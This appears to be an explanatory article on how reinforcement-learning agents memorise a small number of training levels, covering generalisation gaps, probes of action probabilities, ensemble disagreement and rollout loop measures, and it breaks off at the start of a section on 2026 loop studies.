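# How reinforcement-learning agents behave when they have memorised a small number of training environments

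## What does it mean for an agent to memorise its training environments?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its environment, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. A training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Such agents have beaten the best human players at Go and learned to play Atari video games from the screen image alone.

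For a long time, researchers usually tested reinforcement-learning agents in the same environments where they had trained them. An agent that scores well there may have learned how to play the game, in which case it will also do well in a new maze or stage. Or it may have memorised its training environments, which means that it learned what to do in those particular mazes and little of that carries over to new ones. Memorisation is especially likely when the agent has only a few training environments.

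### A maze game and its vocabulary

The difference is easy to see in a small maze game from *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018). At each step, the agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid, or stays where it is. The grid holds a red and a blue diamond worth +1 each, a bomb and a thunderbolt worth −1 each, and a key worth 0.1 that ends the game when the agent picks it up. The agent loses 0.01 each time it tries to walk into a wall. If it has not reached the key after 200 steps, the game stops and it loses 1. The best play is to collect both diamonds, avoid the bomb and the thunderbolt, and then take the key, for a total of 2.1. An agent that collects one diamond and then runs out of time ends with 0.

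The basic version is an empty room of 9 by 9 cells. Two harder versions use a room of 13 by 13 cells, one with eight scattered blocks and the other with long internal walls that form tunnels.

A *level* is one arrangement of walls, objects and starting position. A generator produces each level from a number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same level, and new seeds give a practically endless supply. Zhang and colleagues kept two separate pools of seeds, one for the *training levels* and one for the *held-out levels*. The agent learned only on the training levels. The held-out levels came from the same generator and followed the same rules, but the agent first saw them in the test.

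A *state* is the situation at one moment of the game. In the maze the agent observes the whole state, as an image with separate layers for the walls, the objects and its own position. The *policy* is the rule that turns what the agent observes into a probability for each action, and in all the experiments below it is a neural network. The *action probability* π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s under the policy. For example, a policy might give 0.9 to "left" and 0.025 to each of the four other actions. A *greedy* agent always takes the most probable action, which here is "left". An agent with *sampled* actions picks each action at random according to these probabilities, so it goes left about nine times out of ten.

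One run of the game from the start to the key or the time limit is a *rollout*. The total reward that the agent collects in it is the *return*. Returns differ from level to level and, with sampled actions, from one rollout to the next, so researchers report averages. Let J(π, M) stand for the average return of policy π on level M. Training on N levels M₁, …, M_N aims at a high value of

J_train(π) = (1/N) · [J(π, M₁) + … + J(π, M_N)].

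What one would like is a high average over every level the generator can produce, and the held-out levels give an estimate of that, J_held-out(π). The *generalisation gap* is the difference between the two:

gap = J_train(π) − J_held-out(π).

A *memorised policy* is a policy that succeeds by recognising particular training levels or states and repeating what worked there. The usual reason to suspect one is a large gap between performance on training levels and performance on unseen levels.

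### Perfect training scores, very different agents

Zhang and colleagues trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 levels. For each number of levels, they ran 20 training jobs with different network designs and ranked the agents by their return on the training levels. The table gives the average of the top three agents in the basic maze, all with convolutional networks, the standard type for images.

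| Training levels | Training return | Held-out return | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 |

All of these agents play perfectly in training, so their training returns do not distinguish them. But in a new maze, the agents trained on ten levels do slightly worse than a player who finds one diamond and then runs out of time. In the two harder versions of the game, the training return again reaches the optimum for every number of training levels, while the held-out returns are lower than in the basic room.

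How many levels an agent needs depends heavily on the game. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) designed CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts on the far left and must reach a coin on the far right without touching an obstacle. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply, giving each the same amount of practice. They ran the experiment with both a small network and a deeper one. The table shows the percentage of levels solved.

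| Training levels | Small network: training | Small network: held-out | Deeper network: training | Deeper network: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Cobbe and colleagues found that the small network overfitted substantially (fitting the training levels well at the expense of new ones) with fewer than 4,000 training levels, and still noticeably with 16,000. Among the small-network agents, the one trained on 100 levels had the highest training score but the lowest score on new levels, so choosing by training score would select the wrong agent. The same team found that agents needed far more levels in a maze game where they saw only the cells around them. With 1,000 training mazes, the agent solved 92%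 of those mazes and 68% of new ones, and the gap closed only at about 128,000.

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained agents on a single level of a game based on the dungeons in *The Legend of Zelda*. The player has to fetch a key and leave through a door without being killed by enemies. The agents scored 6.97 out of a possible 8 on their training level. Justesen and colleagues then tested them on four other human-designed levels and two sets of generated ones. In four of these six tests, the agents scored below a player that chose its actions at random. Some of the margins were small (0.28 against 0.38 on the easier generated set) and others were larger (−0.58 against 0.18 on one of the human-designed levels). An agent that had learned nothing would score about as well as the random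 player, so a lower score suggests that training taught the agents habits that hurt them in a new level. Agents trained on four levels instead of one scored 1.91 on that same human-designed level, still far below the maximum.

### How a network comes to memorise

All these experiments used training algorithms of the policy-gradient family. Such an algorithm lets the agent play and compares the reward that followed an action with what the agent could expect from that state. The difference is the advantage, A(s,a). The algorithm then shifts the weights of the network in the direction

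A(s,a) · ∇ log π(a|s),

which raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. Every state s in this calculation comes from a training level, because the agent never visits any other. And the formula contains only the probability that comes out of the network. It is indifferent to which part of the image produced that probability.

Suppose that in one of ten training levels both diamonds lie to the left of the agent and the bomb lies in the top right corner. Going left earns reward, so the algorithm raises the probability of "left" in that state. The network can learn to choose "left" from the position of the diamonds, which would work well in any maze, or from the bomb in the corner, provided that no other training level has a bomb there. The action and the return are the same either way, so the algorithm does not correct a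 network that relies on the bomb. Such a network "recognises" the level only in the sense that its output depends on a feature that happens to distinguish the training levels. In a new maze with a bomb in the top right corner and the diamonds elsewhere, it will still favour "left".

Features of this sort are plentiful when there are few levels. If the generator places the bomb at random on 81 cells, there is a 56% chance that ten levels all have different bomb positions, so that the bomb's position alone identifies the level. The chance that the positions of the bomb and the thunderbolt together identify the level is above 99%. With 10,000 levels, an average of 123 levels share each bomb position, and the right move differs among them. A network that relied on the bomb would therefore lose reward on the training levels, and the training algorithm would correct it.

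Memorising is still possible with more levels. The positions of all five objects would almost certainly be enough to distinguish 10,000 levels, and Zhang and colleagues found that their networks could fit a good number of levels even when the rewards were random. But a rule such as "go to the diamonds" replaces thousands of separate associations, and as the number of levels grows, the rule eventually becomes easier for the network to learn.

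That point depends partly on the network's design. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, so what it learns about a diamond in one cell largely holds for a diamond in any other. A fully connected network has different weights for each cell, so it has to learn the value of a diamond for each one separately. Zhang and colleagues trained both types in the basic maze. The fully connected networks also reached a return of 2.1 in training, whatever the number of levels, but their held-out returns were −0.6, 0.9, 1.6 and 1.9, lower than those of the convolutional networks in every row of the table above.

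The network behind a memorised policy computes its action from the current observation at every step, so it can encode a suitable action for many states of a familiar level, including states a little off the usual route. A memorised policy is therefore more than a fixed list of moves, although Justesen and colleagues described their agents in roughly that way, as having memorised certain sequences of actions.

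### The maze with hidden walls

In an ordinary maze, researchers can rarely tell which feature of the image the network relied on. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) removed nearly all of these features in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*. They used the maze game from Procgen, a suite of 16 games with generated levels that researchers have used for this kind of test since 2020. They hid the walls and the goal, leaving only a green spot that marked the agent's position. The network had a memory, so its action could depend on everything that had happened so far in the rollout. They trained it on 128 mazes.

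The image at the start no longer shows which maze the agent is in, but the agent can soon work this out by moving. If it tries to go up and the spot stays where it is, there must be a wall, and only some of the 128 mazes have a wall there. A few such facts rule out most of the mazes. In the best case, seven yes-or-no facts are enough to identify the right one, since 2⁷ = 128. The agent can then follow the route that led to the goal in that maze during training.

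The agents solved about 85% of the training mazes. In new mazes they did no better than a random policy, and their performance there did not improve at any point in training.

Zisselman and colleagues inferred from these scores that the agents had identified the mazes. They did not check this in the network's memory, but it is hard to find another explanation. An agent that had learned to search a maze systematically would have found the hidden goal in new mazes at least some of the time. Training on 128 mazes did not produce this general method, because knowing the mazes earned more reward.

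When the walls and goal are visible again, the gap is smaller but remains. Zisselman and colleagues also trained ordinary agents on 200 levels of each Procgen game with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm. In Maze, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, the average return was 9.1 on training levels and 5.6 on held-out levels. In Heist, where the agent collects keys in a maze, the averages were 6.1 and 2.4. Doubling the length of training raised the Heist training return to 8.0 but the held-out return only to 2.5.

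### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The test for this gap has hardly changed since the results from 2018 to 2023. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) follows what it describes as the standard Procgen protocol, training on the first 200 levels of each game and testing on levels outside that set. Some recent work still reports results only on training levels. *Shared Actors Need Not Share Critics* (2026), a study of how agents estimate future reward, evaluates them on the same 200 levels they learned on. That is reasonable for its purpose, but these returns don't measure how the agents perform on new levels.

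In September 2026 Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured the gap again, with PPO and 200 training levels, in eight Procgen games. Keshari also measured what a random player scores on exactly the same levels, a reference point that most reports of the gap leave out. The figures for Heist after the longer of two training runs, with sampled actions, are the clearest:

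| Heist, average return | Trained agent | Random player |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 6.94 | 3.54 |
| Held-out levels | 3.00 | 3.15 |

Heist gives a reward of either 10 or 0, so the trained agent solved about 69% of the training levels and 30% of the new ones, while the random player solved about 32% of the new ones. The agent did better than random play only on the levels it had trained on.

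Results from the other games show why the gap should not be read alone. In CoinRun, after the shorter training run, Keshari found a gap of only 0.02, but the agents averaged just 5.7 out of 10 on new levels. They had not learned the game well enough in training for much of a gap to appear. Scores and gaps also depend on whether the agent samples its actions or chooses them greedily, so a reported gap means little unless the reader knows which rule the evaluator used. In Miner, a digging game, the same networks scored 5.93 on held-out levels with sampled actions and 0.60 with greedy ones, while a random player scored 1.17. In FruitBot, the greedy agents did better than the sampled ones. In Heist, the gap after the longer run was 3.94 with sampled actions and 2.62 with greedy ones.

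Keshari worked alone with limited computing power, and the agents after the shorter run were weaker than Procgen agents usually are. The Heist result does not seem to depend on this, because Zisselman and colleagues found much the same with a more usual training set-up. The study used the same number of training levels throughout, so unlike the older experiments, it does not show how the gap shrinks as levels are added.

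A related problem appears in agents that learn a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) trained such models in one room of a four-room grid and tested their predictions in the other rooms, where the same rules of movement applied. When the model received the agent's coordinates on the whole map, its errors grew in the unfamiliar rooms. When it received the distances to nearby obstacles, its errors stayed much more stable. This fits the account above, because the same distances can occur in different rooms, while map coordinates change from room to room. The study is preliminary, though, and measured prediction errors rather than returns.

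No training algorithm can by itself make an agent perform well in new environments after training on only a few. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, point out that this also requires some prior information or structure. Many rules fit a handful of levels but disagree everywhere else, so choosing the right one requires something beyond the levels. The paper's method supplies this in the form of known equations for how the environment changes with quantities such as friction.

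The alternative is to train on more varied environments. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) reports a drone-racing policy trained on many tracks in parallel, with regularisation and a mechanism that switched between tracks. The policy then flew racetracks it had never seen, in simulation and on a real drone, without further training.

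## What can the action probabilities in a single state reveal?

A return adds up the rewards from many decisions, so a low return on a new level does not show which decisions went wrong. To examine a single decision, an evaluator can put the agent in a chosen state, called a *probe state*, and read the probability that the policy gives to each action. Each probe needs only one pass of the observation through the network, so probing thousands of states takes little compute.

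### Choosing the states

Many states are uninformative because the choice of action hardly matters there. In *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018), Huang, Bhatia and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car. On an empty highway the car can speed up or slow down a little without consequence, but it has to brake when the car in front brakes hard. They call states critical when the choice of action matters this much. In a maze, critical states include junctions, dead ends (where the agent has to turn back) and squares beside a hazard. The evaluator can collect these states from rollouts or build them by editing the game.

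To test for memorisation, the evaluator also needs matched states from training levels and held-out levels. For example, the evaluator can pair a junction in a training maze with a junction in a new maze, choosing both so that the goal is four steps to the left. The correct action in both is "left". If the policy gives "left" a probability of 0.95 in the first and 0.10 in the second, it must be responding to a difference between the two images that doesn't affect the correct action.

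The evaluator has to know the right action in each state. In a maze, a planning program can supply it by finding the shortest route from every square. It is best to choose the list of states before looking at any probabilities, because a few striking errors are easy to find in almost any policy.

### From scores to probabilities

The last layer of a policy network produces one number for each action, called a score or logit. The softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities:

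π(a|s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b),

where the sum runs over all the actions. Suppose the scores for up, down, left and right are 4, 1, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7, 1 and 1, which add up to 59.3. Dividing by this sum gives probabilities of about 0.92, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.02. Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 14, 11, 10 and 10 would give the same result.

Four things are worth recording for each probe state. The first two are the top action, here "up", and its margin over the runner-up, here 0.92 − 0.05 = 0.87. The third is the policy entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are:

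H(s) = −Σ_a π(a|s) · ln π(a|s).

In the example, the four terms are 0.08, 0.14, 0.07 and 0.07, which sum to an entropy of 0.36 nats (the unit that goes with the natural logarithm). Entropy is zero when one action is certain, and its maximum for four actions is ln 4 = 1.39, when each has a probability of 0.25. The fourth quantity is the probability of the action that the planner finds best. If that action is "left", the policy gives it a probability of only 0.02.

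In some games, several actions do the same thing, and their probabilities need to be added together before the entropy is calculated. Procgen games have 15 actions, but Keshari found that only 4 to 11 of them have distinct effects, depending on the game. Suppose three actions all move the agent left and each has a probability of 0.3, while a fourth action has a probability of 0.1. The entropy is 1.31, which suggests indecision, but the agent goes left nine times out of ten. Adding the three probabilities together first reduces the entropy to 0.33. In the eight games that Keshari studied, between 32% and 66% of the measured entropy came from duplicate actions.

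### Drawing a map of the whole maze

An evaluator can probe every open square in a maze rather than a few. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) did this in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* for an agent that looks for cheese, and drew its policy as a field of arrows. They placed the agent on each open square in turn, left the rest of the maze unchanged, and ran the network on the resulting image. Each square's arrow has the horizontal component π(right) − π(left) and the vertical component π(up) − π(down). If the policy gives 0.7 to right, 0.1 to left, 0.03 to up, 0.07 to down and 0.1 to staying put, the arrow extends 0.6 to the right and 0.04 down.

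The arrows don't distinguish a policy that gives 0.5 to left and 0.5 to right from one that gives every action the same probability, because neither produces an arrow. Colouring each square by the policy's entropy there separates the two cases, and marking every square where the most probable action differs from the planner's shows the errors. The agent may never reach some of the marked squares, so it helps to draw its usual route on the same map.

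### Four readings of a probe state

An evaluator can learn little from the action probabilities without comparing them with the planner's answer. The table gives an example of each of the four main cases.

| Reading | Up | Down | Left | Right | Best action | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | up | 0.36 |
| Confident and wrong | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | left | 0.36 |
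| Uncertain | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | left | 1.38 |
| Indifferent between equally good actions | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.02 | up or left | 0.86 |

The first two rows have the same probabilities and differ only in which action is best. The last row has fairly high entropy, but the policy makes no mistake there, since both routes are equally short.

A confident error on a held-out level suggests memorisation when the agent chooses correctly in the matched training state. For example, across 100 matched pairs, the most probable action might be correct in 95 of the training states but only 55 of the held-out states, and in 40 of the 45 held-out errors the wrong action might have a probability above 0.9. An agent that had never learned the game would have failed in the training states too. If the new images had failed to trigger anything the network had learned, the probabilities would probably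 be spread out. A confident error suggests that something in the new image strongly triggers an action that earned reward in another level, as when the bomb in the top right corner made the agent go left in the earlier example.

Confident errors don't prove that an agent has memorised its training environments. It may instead have learned a general rule that is wrong, such as heading for the corner where the cheese always was in training.

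### Agents are often confident in levels they have never seen

Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, tested whether a rise in entropy alone could warn that an agent had entered an unfamiliar state. They trained agents on only four levels of the platform game CoinRun, starting 40 training runs and keeping the eight agents that reached the maximum return in training. They then collected states from the four familiar levels and from new ones, and measured how well entropy distinguished the two groups. They used the AUC, which is the chance that a random state from a new level has a higher entropy than a random state from a familiar one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

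The median for the fully trained agents was 0.63, and the worst of the eight scored 0.52, hardly better than guessing. Sedlmeier and colleagues got 0.74 from the same networks after the first training update, when the agents could barely play. They suggest that a network initially represents general features of the image and later mainly those that help it earn reward, which may be less useful for recognising something new. The trained agents had mastered a handful of levels and were often about as confident outside them. The experiment tested only whether new states could be recognised, not whether the agent chose the wrong action in them.

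Keshari's results show that average entropy is also a poor guide to performance. In Miner, entropy was 77% of its maximum, yet agents that sampled their actions did far better than random play on new levels. In BigFish, entropy was lower, at 73%, but the agents' return on new levels was not clearly better than that of random play.

### How training can produce confidence by accident

An agent can also assign a high probability to one action when another is equally good. For example, if two routes around a block are equally short, policy-gradient training may still lead the agent to give one of them a probability of 0.95.

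In a single state where the scores can change freely, training by policy gradient changes the score of action a at the rate

π_a · (r_a − J),

where r_a is the reward of the action and J is the average reward under the current policy. The factor π_a is there because the agent learns about an action only when it tries it. If two actions both earn a reward of 1, the bracket is the same for both, but the more probable action has the larger π_a and so its score rises faster. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a paper on language models, gives the resulting drift in the odds between them:

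d/dt ln(π₁/π₂) = (π₁ − π₂)(1 − J).

For example, suppose two actions with reward 1 start at probabilities of 0.40 and 0.30, and a third with reward 0 starts at 0.30. When the average reward J reaches 0.99, the probabilities are about 0.71, 0.28 and 0.01, even though the first action was never better than the second. The drift slows as J approaches its maximum, because 1 − J approaches zero.

Real training uses a limited number of sampled actions, which makes the effect stronger. In 2026, the research group Geodesic simulated this with a toy model of three actions, two of which had the same high reward. All the runs started with equal probabilities for these two, but some ended up strongly favouring one and some the other, depending on which action the agent happened to sample in the first few steps. The runs differed more when each update used fewer samples and a larger learning rate. Geodesic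 calls these "rich-get-richer" dynamics and says that a toy model does not prove that they occur in large language models.

Researchers disagree about how unavoidable this is. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that it follows from maximising expected return, regardless of exploration or regularisation. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) makes a weaker claim, that sampling may reduce variety in practice, and does not present this as a theorem that exact updates must always collapse. Sinha and colleagues do show that collapse can happen in a simple game, played on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions. An agent trained with GRPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, ended up going almost always to the same region.

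An agent can even lock in a worse action. In *Beyond variance reduction* (2020), Chung, Thomas and colleagues studied a choice between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0. A policy-gradient algorithm subtracts a baseline from each reward, and they deliberately set the baseline at −1. The bad action therefore scored 0 − (−1) = 1 and became more probable each time the agent tried it. The agent settled on the bad action in between 5% and 22% of the runs, depending on the step size. In a similar problem with three actions, the agent settled on the best action in the runs they show with the more usual baseline, the expected return. In ordinary training, agents should therefore permanently lock in a bad action less often than they lock in one of several equally good actions.

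Action probabilities also depend on the entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping them spread out. Many training set-ups include one so that the agent keeps exploring. In a single state, the best policy under a bonus of weight c gives each action a probability proportional to exp(r_a/c), where r_a is the action's reward. If two actions differ in reward by 0.02, a weight of 0.01 leads to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and a weight of 0.02 leads to 0.73 and 0.27. An agent trained with the smaller weight would look much more confident, even though both agents had learned the same thing about the game. Comparing matched states within one agent is therefore safer than comparing the entropies of agents with different training settings.

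In principle, the entropy bonus also works against lock-in, because equal rewards give equal probabilities in this formula. But Sinha and colleagues' agent settled on one of the four regions even though it had an entropy bonus too.

### Agents that learn values instead of probabilities

Some agents, such as those trained with DQN, don't produce action probabilities. For each action a in state s, they learn a value Q(s,a), which estimates the total reward the agent will collect if it takes that action now and plays well afterwards. The agent then takes the action with the highest value. A softmax would turn these values into numbers that look like probabilities, but the agent doesn't use those numbers to choose its actions.

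The evaluator can compare the actions' values instead of their probabilities. Suppose four actions have values of 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and −1. The margin between the best action and the runner-up is only 0.1, so it hardly matters which of the first three the agent takes. Huang and colleagues use a different margin, the best value minus the average of all the values. In this example it is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, which reflects the danger of the fourth action. They found this margin more reliable than entropy for identifying critical states, even in agents for which both could be computed. They also point out that ordinary training for maximum return can make a policy put nearly all its probability on one action in every state, so that every state looks critical.

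Both margins are in units of reward, so a margin of 0.5 is large in a game with a maximum return of 1 and tiny in a game where agents score in the hundreds. The values are also only estimates, so the network can give a high value to a disastrous action in an unfamiliar level.

### Nine networks beside the lava

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) reported an example of this in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*. Their levels were 5-by-5 grids with walls, one goal and one cell of lava. The agent earned +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for stepping into the lava, and either event ended the game. Otherwise, the game ended after 50 steps with a reward of 0. Kenton and colleagues treated running out of time on a new level as an acceptable failure and touching the lava as a catastrophe.

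Nine DQN networks were trained separately, each from a different random starting point. One of the probe states comes from a level that none of the networks had seen. The agent is right next to the lava, with the whole map in view, and going left would be fatal. Eight networks gave some other action the highest value, but one gave the highest value to going left, so an agent controlled by that network alone would have walked into the lava.

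When Kenton and colleagues averaged the nine values for each action, "left" no longer had the highest value. One network's mistake has little effect on the average. For instance, if eight networks value "left" at −0.9 and the ninth at +0.8, the average is −0.71. OATML, the Oxford research group where part of the team worked, says averaging reduces the risk from a "spuriously high" value in a single network.

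Kenton and colleagues trained agents on different numbers of levels, up to 1,000, until their performance on those levels stopped improving. Even after training on 1,000 levels, the ordinary DQN agents still walked into the lava on some new ones. Averaging substantially reduced these catastrophes, as did a separate classifier that learned to recognise and block fatal moves. However, with more than 100 training levels, the agents with this classifier solved fewer new levels than the ordinary ones, possibly because it blocked too many moves.

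In a harder version of the game, agents at first saw only the cells around them and uncovered the map as they moved. They solved fewer new levels than in the original version but walked into the lava about as often. This makes sense if they were misjudging lava they could see, since neighbouring cells are visible in both versions.

Averaging worked much less well in CoinRun. Kenton and colleagues used a simplified version in which lava was the only danger, and trained five PPO agents separately on each of four training sets, which ranged from 10 to 200 levels. Neither averaging the agents' action scores nor letting the agents vote significantly reduced falls into the lava compared with a single agent, apart from a slight improvement with 10 training levels.

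The likely reason is the length of a jump. OATML explains that about five steps can pass between the jump and the landing, and the agent cannot steer in mid-air. In the grid, the fatal decision comes one step before the lava, and correcting it is enough. In CoinRun, a good jump may require several well-coordinated decisions, and OATML suspects that combining agents makes the actions less consistent from one step to the next.

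### Disagreement as a warning sign

The same five CoinRun agents were more useful for predicting falls than for preventing them. Each PPO agent also estimates how much reward it will collect from the current state. Kenton and colleagues combined the average of the five estimates, μ, with their disagreement, measured by the standard deviation σ, in a warning score, U = αμ + βσ, where α and β are adjustable weights. They tested it on 1,000 new levels. For agents trained on 10 levels, adding σ to the average improved predictions of a fall in the next step. It helped less for falls up to ten steps ahead, and less for agents trained on more levels. Such a warning could prompt the agent to ask a human for help, but one step before a fall the agent may already be in the air.

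The entropy of one network's action probabilities can't show whether it disagrees with another network. Suppose one agent gives "up" a probability of 0.92 and "down" 0.05, and another gives "down" 0.92 and "up" 0.05. Each looks confident, with an entropy of only 0.36 nats, but their average gives about 0.48 to both actions and has an entropy of 0.84 nats. The difference, about half a nat, measures how much they disagree. Two agents that both give 0.48 to each action would have the same average but no disagreement.

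For N agents with action probabilities p₁, …, p_N and average p̄, the general formula is

disagreement = H(p̄) − (1/N) · [H(p₁) + … + H(p_N)].

Researchers use this quantity to estimate *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from having seen too little and would shrink with more training levels. The second term, the average entropy, represents the uncertainty that would remain. Lock-in makes this division only rough for policies, since two agents may disagree about a junction only because they settled on different, equally good routes. The planner can rule out this explanation.

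Training many agents takes a lot of computation. Dropout, which here means running one network many times while randomly switching off some of its units, takes less. *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) did this 100 times per decision with PPO agents in FrozenLake, a grid game with holes in the ice. When the disagreement between runs and their average entropy together exceeded a threshold, the agent asked a language model for advice. This brought no consistent improvement on new maps of the familiar size, but on maps of a different size the agent and language model together reached an average reward of 0.95 out of 1. That score is weaker evidence for the uncertainty measure than it appears, because in one configuration the agent consulted the language model at nearly every step, so the measure did little to select when to ask. Dropout had also done worse than the ordinary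 agent in Kenton and colleagues' CoinRun experiment.

The agent's response to a warning greatly affects its score. Zisselman and colleagues tested ensembles in the Procgen maze game, where a single PPO agent scored 5.6 on new levels. An ensemble that took a random action whenever its members failed to agree scored 6.2. One that instead switched to a second policy, trained to explore, scored 8.2.

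Agreement is less informative than disagreement, because agents that learned from the same few levels can all pick up the same misleading feature. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) measured a related weakness in five networks that predict an environment's next state. The correlation between the networks' disagreement and their prediction error was 0.68 when a policy trained for the task chose the actions, but only 0.03 when the actions were random and led away from familiar situations. These networks do not choose actions, but the result suggests that disagreement may stop working as a warning in unfamiliar situations, where an agent most needs one.

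The entropy of a robot's planned actions would not detect when the robot is confidently wrong. One response is to measure unfamiliarity directly as well. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) combines an entropy measure with a detector for unusual camera observations.

No method has yet proved dependable across many environments. In the largest comparison, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 ways of deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert, in 19 environments that included Procgen games. None was consistently the best, and all did substantially worse than the best possible decisions about when to ask for help.

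## What do long rollouts reveal that single states do not?

A probe state shows what the agent is likely to do next, but not where that leads. An agent that takes a wrong turn loses two steps if it turns round at the next square, but it can lose the whole game if it then goes back to the same wrong turn each time. To find out which happens, the evaluator has to let the agent play on and record where it goes.

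### One agent in familiar and new mazes

Zhang and colleagues drew step-by-step pictures of several rollouts in the tunnel version of their maze game. Most of them show Agent-1, which trained on ten levels and samples its actions.

In one of its training mazes, Agent-1 walks down to a diamond, retraces much of its route, crosses to the other diamond and takes the key, all in a little over 30 steps. In another training maze, it has both diamonds after about 25 steps but then wanders for about another 25 before it reaches the key. The game doesn't penalise extra steps, so the agent still earns the full reward of 2.1.

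In a new maze, Agent-1 starts in the top left corner and takes the diamond beside it within the first few steps, which brings its reward to 1.00. It never leaves that corner. At the last step before the time limit of 200, its reward is down to 0.52, and the other diamond, the bomb, the thunderbolt and the key are still in place. Only the 0.01 penalty for walking into a wall can explain the loss, so the agent must have tried to walk into walls about 48 times, or roughly once every four steps. The penalty of 1 for running out of time then brings its return to −0.48. An agent that explored the whole maze but never found the key could have ended with the same return, so the return alone is not enough to tell that Agent-1 stayed in one corner.

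Zhang and colleagues also followed Agent-2, which had trained on 10,000 levels. It found its way around easily, even from a starting square where Agent-1 had stayed stuck until time ran out. But they show Agent-2 only in a training maze, so the evidence for how it moves in a new one is still its average return on held-out levels.

Zhang and colleagues also warn that they hand-picked mazes they thought representative, and that a single rollout can go well or badly by chance. They treat the pictures as a supplement to the averages.

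In *Rogue-Gym*, Kanagawa and Kaneko (2019) report both an agent's action probabilities in one state and the rollout that followed. The agent earns reward in their dungeon game by collecting gold and taking the stairs to the next floor. They trained it on ten dungeons and tested it in a new one, where the nearest gold was above the starting square and the stairs were to the right. At the start, the agent gave "left" a probability of 85% and "up" 0.1%. After 100 steps it was stuck in a passage, and its average score over ten rollouts was 0.6.

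Another agent, trained on 40 dungeons with a penalty on large network weights, did little better in the opening state. It gave "up" a probability of only 1% and tended to go down, which Kanagawa and Kaneko did not consider an effective move either. Yet it averaged 503.9 and often reached deeper floors. An evaluator who tested only the opening state would have marked both agents wrong and missed that one of them recovers from its mistakes. The example covers a single, fairly easy dungeon, and it does not show whether the weight penalty or the number of training levels helped, because the agents differ in both.

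### Turning rollouts into data

An evaluator who shows pictures of a few rollouts can easily choose unrepresentative ones, even unintentionally. They can avoid this by calculating the same measures for every rollout on a fixed list of levels.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Typical result for a stuck agent |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct states | Count the different states in the rollout | Stops growing early |
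| Revisit share | Share of steps spent in states already visited | Close to 100% |
| Cycle length | Steps between a state and the next return to it | Short, with the same cycle repeating |
| Invalid actions | Share of actions that change nothing, such as walking into a wall | Often high |
| Timeouts | Share of rollouts that reach the time limit | High |
| Progress | Length of the shortest route to the goal, at each step | Goes up and down around the same value |

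Suppose the agent visits ten squares in the order A, B, C, B, C, B, C, B, C, B. The cycle length is two. The revisit share is one minus the ratio of distinct states to recorded states, which is 70% here because only three of the ten states are distinct. This share tends to rise with the length of the rollout, because a maze has a limited number of squares, so comparisons between rollouts are fair only if they cover the same number of steps.

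A high revisit share does not distinguish an agent that explores several dead ends from one that goes back and forth between two squares. *TIDE* (2026), a set of measures for agents built on language models, uses a stricter one. It counts a cycle as a loop only if the agent has just completed the same cycle, with the same states and actions:

loop ratio = steps spent repeating the previous cycle / all steps.

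In the example, the agent makes nine moves. It goes from B to C and back, then repeats that cycle three times. The repeats take six of the nine moves, so the loop ratio is 6/9, or 67%. *OdysseyArena* (2026), a benchmark for language models, uses a similar ratio for immediate repeats that make no progress.

The evaluator also has to decide when two states are the same. In the maze game, a state includes the agent's position and the objects still on the map. When Agent-1 retraced its route after collecting a diamond, it passed through new states because the diamond was gone. Comparing only positions would have made a nearly perfect rollout look repetitive.

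These numbers mean little without a comparison, because a random player also revisits squares and walks into walls. If an agent moves efficiently on training levels but circles on held-out levels of similar size, as Agent-1 did, that suggests memorisation.

### Loops in studies from 2026

Several studies from 2026 count loops, but most concern language-model agents, and none compares training levels with held-out levels in the way just described. They are useful here mainly for showing how well the measures work.

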